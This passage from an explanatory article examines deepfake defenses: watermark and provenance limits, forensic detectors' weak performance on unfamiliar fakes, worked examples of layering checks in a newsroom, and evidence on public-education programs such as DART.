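OpenAI said in its documentation, which NBC quoted, that metadata was "not a silver bullet" and that people could easily remove it, by accident or on purpose. It also acknowledged in the system card that provenance had no single solution. Farid, Lyu's former thesis supervisor, told 404 Media that the quick removal of the visible mark was predictable but wasn't a reason to stop using watermarks. He was more worried that somebody else would soon release a comparable model without any safeguards.

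OpenAI has since opened part of its checking to the public. The checker it previewed in May 2026 covered only images at first, and in July OpenAI added audio and a way for other organizations to build the check into their own software. This partly meets Lyu's request for outside testing. However, OpenAI had discontinued Sora by 26 April, before the preview, and the checker supports images, audio and PDFs but not video.

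## Detection, public education and the case for combining defenses

When a photo carries no watermark or signed record, a newsroom can still use forensic detection, which is Lyu's specialty. In June 2024, he wrote that detectors become less effective once somebody compresses or resizes a file, that their training data can bias them, and that attackers can trick them. Most detectors give a yes-or-no answer that a non-expert can't check. They also tend to catch a deepfake only after it has spread.

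### Triage and evidence

How much these faults matter depends on what the detector is used for. In his 2024 position paper, Lyu distinguishes between triage (picking out likely fakes from many files) and evidence (showing why a particular file is fake).

If a platform receives a million uploads a day and 1,000 of them are fake, a detector that catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine uploads will flag 800 fakes and 99,900 genuine uploads. Fewer than one flagged upload in 100 is fake, so a flag is very weak evidence that any particular upload is fake. The detector is still useful for triage, because moderators can find most of the fakes by reviewing 100,700 uploads instead of a million.

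Triage detectors are usually neural networks. Lyu points out that when one reports 70% confidence that a video is fake, a person learns little about the reasons. For evidence, he turns to detectors that look for a specific, understandable error. One of his methods exploits the way face-swapping software fits a flat image of a face onto a moving head. The method estimates the head's direction from the whole face, then again from the central part alone. The two directions nearly agree in a real video but can differ noticeably in a face swap, especially when the person looks away from the camera. An analyst can show that difference to an editor or a court.

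But a forger can understand the error too and train a generator to avoid it. Such methods also work only under certain conditions. For example, comparing the reflections in someone's eyes requires a sharp view of the eyes, which a compressed copy of the hug photo might not provide.

Lyu suggests using a triage detector to narrow down the content and an evidence detector to examine what remains. That seems sensible, although the fakes that triage misses, 200 a day on the imaginary platform, would never reach the evidence detector.

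### How detectors do on unfamiliar fakes

Lyu's 2024 paper cites the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2020 contest sponsored by Facebook and others, as evidence that detectors struggle outside the laboratory. The best algorithm was about 85% accurate on the synthesized data but only 65% accurate on the test set. Generators and detectors have changed a great deal since.

Newer studies often report AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50%.

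Lyu coauthored one such study, *Celeb-DF++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The team assembled 53,196 fake videos of 59 celebrities, made with 22 methods. Some methods swap faces, some copy another person's expressions onto a face, and some move the lips to match a recording. The researchers tested 24 detectors trained on an older dataset. The average AUC was 80.9% on the team's previous benchmark, which used a single face-swapping method, and 73.8% on the new one.

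The results for individual detectors are more worrying than the averages. ForAda, which two of the same researchers had helped to build, was the top detector on the old benchmark, but its score fell from 95.7% there to 75.1% on the new videos. Xception, a design from 2019, scored 79.1% on the new videos, so anyone who had chosen the old benchmark's leader would have done worse than someone using a six-year-old detector.

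In another test, the researchers retrained eight detectors on face swaps alone. The best of them, Effort, scored 99% on videos from one face-swapping tool but 48.8%, slightly worse than guessing, on those from SadTalker, which animates a face to match speech. Compression also lowered the eight detectors' average score, from 72.1% on uncompressed videos to 69.9% after medium compression and 62.4% after heavy compression.

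Lyu has also warned that detectors could be biased against marginalized groups. Celeb-DF++ is of little use for checking this, since 52 of its 59 celebrities are white, four are African American and three are Asian.

Fakes that people share seem even harder to detect. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a collection of deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lose roughly half their AUC on it. A near-perfect detector that lost half its AUC would do about as well as guessing, which scores 50%. Commercial systems did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, and *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that the results were markedly lower than vendors' marketing claims. For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025), Pirogov and Artemev made more than 500,000 deepfake images to mimic real conditions. Fewer than half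 of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 60%.

Lyu's own tool, the DeepFake-o-meter, runs open-source detectors, so these results are a reason to be cautious about it. It may include better detectors than those studied, but a user with a single photo has no easy way to tell whether it does.

Benchmark scores rise without much improvement elsewhere. In his 2023 slides for NIST, Lyu blamed detectors that learn "circumstantial attributes." If the fakes in a training set are blurrier than the real videos, for example, a detector can do well by learning to recognize blur, then fail on a sharp fake or a blurry real video. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites a comparison of benchmarks that attributed much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts.

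Detectors are also vulnerable to deliberate attacks. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) tested seven leading detectors from 2024 and 2025 and found that attacks weakened even the best one.

### Lyu's case for combining defenses

Lyu made his clearest call for combining defenses in the conclusions of the NIST slides. Some of the slides are dated May 2023, but another shows social media posts from November. He wrote that there was no "silver bullet" and that "we need all" of provenance, watermarking, reactive forensics and active forensics. Reactive forensics includes detecting fakes and working out which model made them, known as attribution. Active forensics means interfering with a generator's training or output, as with the invisible noise he proposed to Congress in 2019.

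The slides don't explain why all four are necessary, but the reason is that they fail in different circumstances. Signed records, for example, are hard to use in live video calls. In the 2024 paper, Lyu describes a check that suits calls much better. Software varies the pattern of light on the caller's screen and looks for the same variation on the caller's face. A real face reflects the light automatically, whereas a face-swapping program has to imitate the reflection in real time. Lyu and two colleagues developed a version that uses reflections in the eyes. The check would be useless for a still image such as the hug photo.

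The same paper makes a more general argument with a hypothetical curve. The horizontal axis is the time an average person who isn't looking for deepfakes takes to notice one, and the vertical axis is the cost of making it. At the left are cheap fakes that get past someone scrolling through posts. The cost then climbs steeply, because a more attentive viewer will spot the flaws that easy tools leave behind, and removing them takes work. At the right are expensive, carefully made fakes that an average person won't catch in any reasonable time.

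Better generators lower this curve, and defenses raise it. Regulation and mandatory watermarks increase a forger's costs, while education and detection help people notice fakes sooner. If people take a minute to notice a $10 fake and training cuts this to 20 seconds, a forger who wants the full minute has to pay for a better fake, much as if a new law had raised the price. The two kinds of measures can therefore add up, even if each works only some of the time.

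Lyu says he based the curve on experience rather than data and suggests testing it with user studies. The curve may already be out of date. In the University at Buffalo's *Deepfakes Are Getting Harder To Detect—and More Dangerous*, a 2026 adaptation of his article for The Conversation, he writes that consumer tools have pushed the technical barrier "almost to zero" and that "looking harder at pixels" will no longer be adequate. If he is right, much of the steep middle section has gone, because easily made fakes now withstand the kind of attention that used to expose them. Training people to look for flaws would then gain them little time.

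### A thousand images

A hypothetical batch of 1,000 images gives a rough idea of how much combining defenses helps. A newsroom first checks the images for watermarks and signatures, then runs a forensic detector on the rest. The detector catches 80% of AI images and wrongly flags 10% of real ones. Cropping defeats 55% of watermarks, as in the Reuters test.

| Images | Settled by a watermark or signature | Then flagged by the detector | Flagged if the newsroom uses only the detector |
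|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real, signed | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 600 real, unsigned | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 AI, watermarked | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 100 AI, watermarked and cropped | 45 | 44 | 80 |
| 100 AI, unmarked | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Watermarks identify 145 AI images, and signatures clear 100 real ones. The detector then finds another 124 AI images, misses 31 and wrongly flags 60 real ones. On its own, the detector would find 240 AI images, miss 60 and wrongly flag 70 real ones. Combining the checks cuts misses almost in half but reduces false positives by only a seventh.

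All of the improvement comes from images that somebody marked or signed. The newsroom misses 20 of the 100 unmarked AI images with or without the extra checks, and a competent deceiver would send an unmarked image. The checks help against that person only indirectly, by settling 245 easier cases and leaving the staff more time for the other 755.

The example assumes that the watermark check never reports a mark on a real image, that nobody forges a mark or signature, and that the signers are honest. It also assumes that the detector does equally well on every group of AI images, which is optimistic because the edits that damage a watermark can also damage forensic traces, and unmarked images may come from unfamiliar generators. If the detector caught only 60% of the cropped images and 40% of the unmarked ones, the combined checks would miss 82 AI images, compared with 120 for the detector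 alone. Of those 82, 60 would be unmarked.

Forgery would undermine the result more. If someone put a generator's watermark on just 12 of the unsigned real photos, the combined checks would wrongly flag about 71 real images, one more than the detector alone. Those 12 errors would also be unusually serious, because the newsroom would take the watermark as proof that the photos were AI-generated.

### Training people

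In the 2024 paper, Lyu calls for more public education about synthetic media, especially for teenagers and older people, and wants companies to cover it in cybersecurity training. His Center for Information Integrity also led the Deception Awareness and Resilience Training (DART) project, which teaches older adults to recognize online deception.

The National Science Foundation gave DART a $5 million grant that ran from September 2022 to August 2025, according to University at Buffalo's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Track F*. The project consists of a self-paced online course, a simulated social network for practice, and a set of mobile games. One game, Deepcover, introduces terms such as "cipher" through a tile-matching puzzle similar to Tetris (University at Buffalo, 2024). The game also covers a wide range of online schemes, which matters because knowing such terms does little to protect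 people from a cloned voice asking for money.

Lyu's team doesn't appear to have published results showing that DART makes people better at spotting deception. The University at Buffalo's *Adult Consent to Participate in a Research Study* (2026) describes a planned evaluation of an online scam-prevention course, with Lyu as one of the two investigators. Some 200 to 250 people will take a 12-question test before the course and another test after completing it. Those who agree will also be interviewed about six weeks later. The form mentions no control group, so it may be hard to separate the effect of the course from the effect of taking a test twice.

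The tests cover types of scam, warning signs and ways to protect oneself. Someone could learn all of that and still be no better at telling a scam from a genuine message. In *Spot the Scam* (2026), researchers randomly assigned younger and older adults to different conditions and had them judge real and scam emails before and after. The training didn't improve their ability to tell the two apart, but it made them more likely to call any email a scam.

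For example, suppose a person judges 50 scams and 50 honest emails. Before training, she flags 30 of the scams and 10 of the honest emails, so she is right 70 times out of 100. Afterward she flags 38 scams and 17 honest emails, and is right 71 times. A test that included only scams would suggest a big improvement. Lyu's 2019 story about the child who came to distrust every video he showed her illustrates the same problem.

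At least one other course has done better. In *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience*, Moore and Hancock (2022) reported that a one-hour online course raised older adults' accuracy at distinguishing true news from fake news from 64% to 85%, while a control group went from 55% to 57%. The groups started nine points apart, but that difference can hardly explain a gain of 21 points. The course taught specific skills for identifying misinformation. According to *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026), anti-fraud programs for older adults mostly promote general awareness, and very few teach people to recognize signs of deception.

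Lyu's support for education is in slight tension with his later claim that the main line of defense will shift away from human judgment. The abstract of an earlier grant in the same program, apparently for DART's first phase, described "inoculated" users as a possible "first line of defense." But Lyu has not given up on education, since the consent form for the new evaluation dates from a month after his December 2025 article.

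The two positions are compatible if education teaches people how to handle suspicious situations rather than how to spot flaws in images or audio. A grandfather may be unable to hear that a voice is synthetic but still know to hang up and call his grandson's usual number. Similarly, Moore and Hancock's students became more likely to use strategies for identifying misinformation online. The 2024 paper's suggestion that education will help people notice deepfakes faster no longer fits, at least if it means noticing them by eye or ear.

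### Labels that attract viewers

In the 2024 paper, Lyu also warns that labeling a video as a deepfake can backfire, because curious people may watch it and so spread it further. He cites "Shan et al. (2022)" for this, apparently by mistake, since his reference list gives that as a paper on identifying the model that made a face-swap video. The list also includes a paper with the same title by Shan Jia, Xin Li and Lyu, so "Shan" is probably Jia's first name. It isn't clear which study of labels he had in mind, and without it the warning is only a plausible guess.

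Even if labels attract viewers, they could reduce deception. If a label raised a video's audience from 1,000 to 1,500 but cut the share who believed it from 60% to 20%, the number of people deceived would fall from 600 to 300. But every additional viewer of a sexual deepfake harms the person depicted, even if the viewer knows it is fake, so a platform should remove it rather than label it.

### When more checks add confusion

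A critic of Lyu's approach could argue that several unreliable signals may be worse than one, because people won't know how to interpret them. Ziv's worry about false confidence applies here, as does the opposite worry that people will see conflicting results and give up.

If the newsroom ran the detector on all 1,000 images, the detector would flag 10 of the 100 signed real photos and miss 29 of the 145 AI images with readable watermarks. It would therefore contradict the signature or watermark on 39 images whose status the newsroom already knew. Using several detectors can make this worse. If five detectors each wrongly flag 10% of real photos, and their mistakes are independent, 41% of real photos will get at least one false flag. Real detectors tend to share some mistakes, so the figure would probably be lower. The politician's office could upload the genuine hug photo to a site like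 the DeepFake-o-meter and quote whichever detector called it a fake.

Part of the answer is to use the checks in order, as the newsroom did at first, and stop when one settles the question. Another part comes from Lyu's complaint in his slides that detectors have no option for "I am not sure" and so must classify every input. He meant this as a criticism of detectors, but it also supports layering.

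The detector flagged 184 of the 755 images that watermarks and signatures left unsettled, and 67% of the flagged images were AI-generated. A stricter cutoff might catch only 40% of the AI images but wrongly flag 1% of the real ones. The detector would then flag 62 AI images and six real ones, so 91% of the flagged images would be AI-generated. The other 687 images, 93 of them AI-generated, would be labeled "not sure."

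An editor on deadline may not welcome 687 "not sure" answers, but each one is a reason to phone the photographer, which a wrong answer might not be. How the public would respond is less clear. If readers react like the people in the email study, more warnings could make them suspicious of everything, which would help the politician's office.
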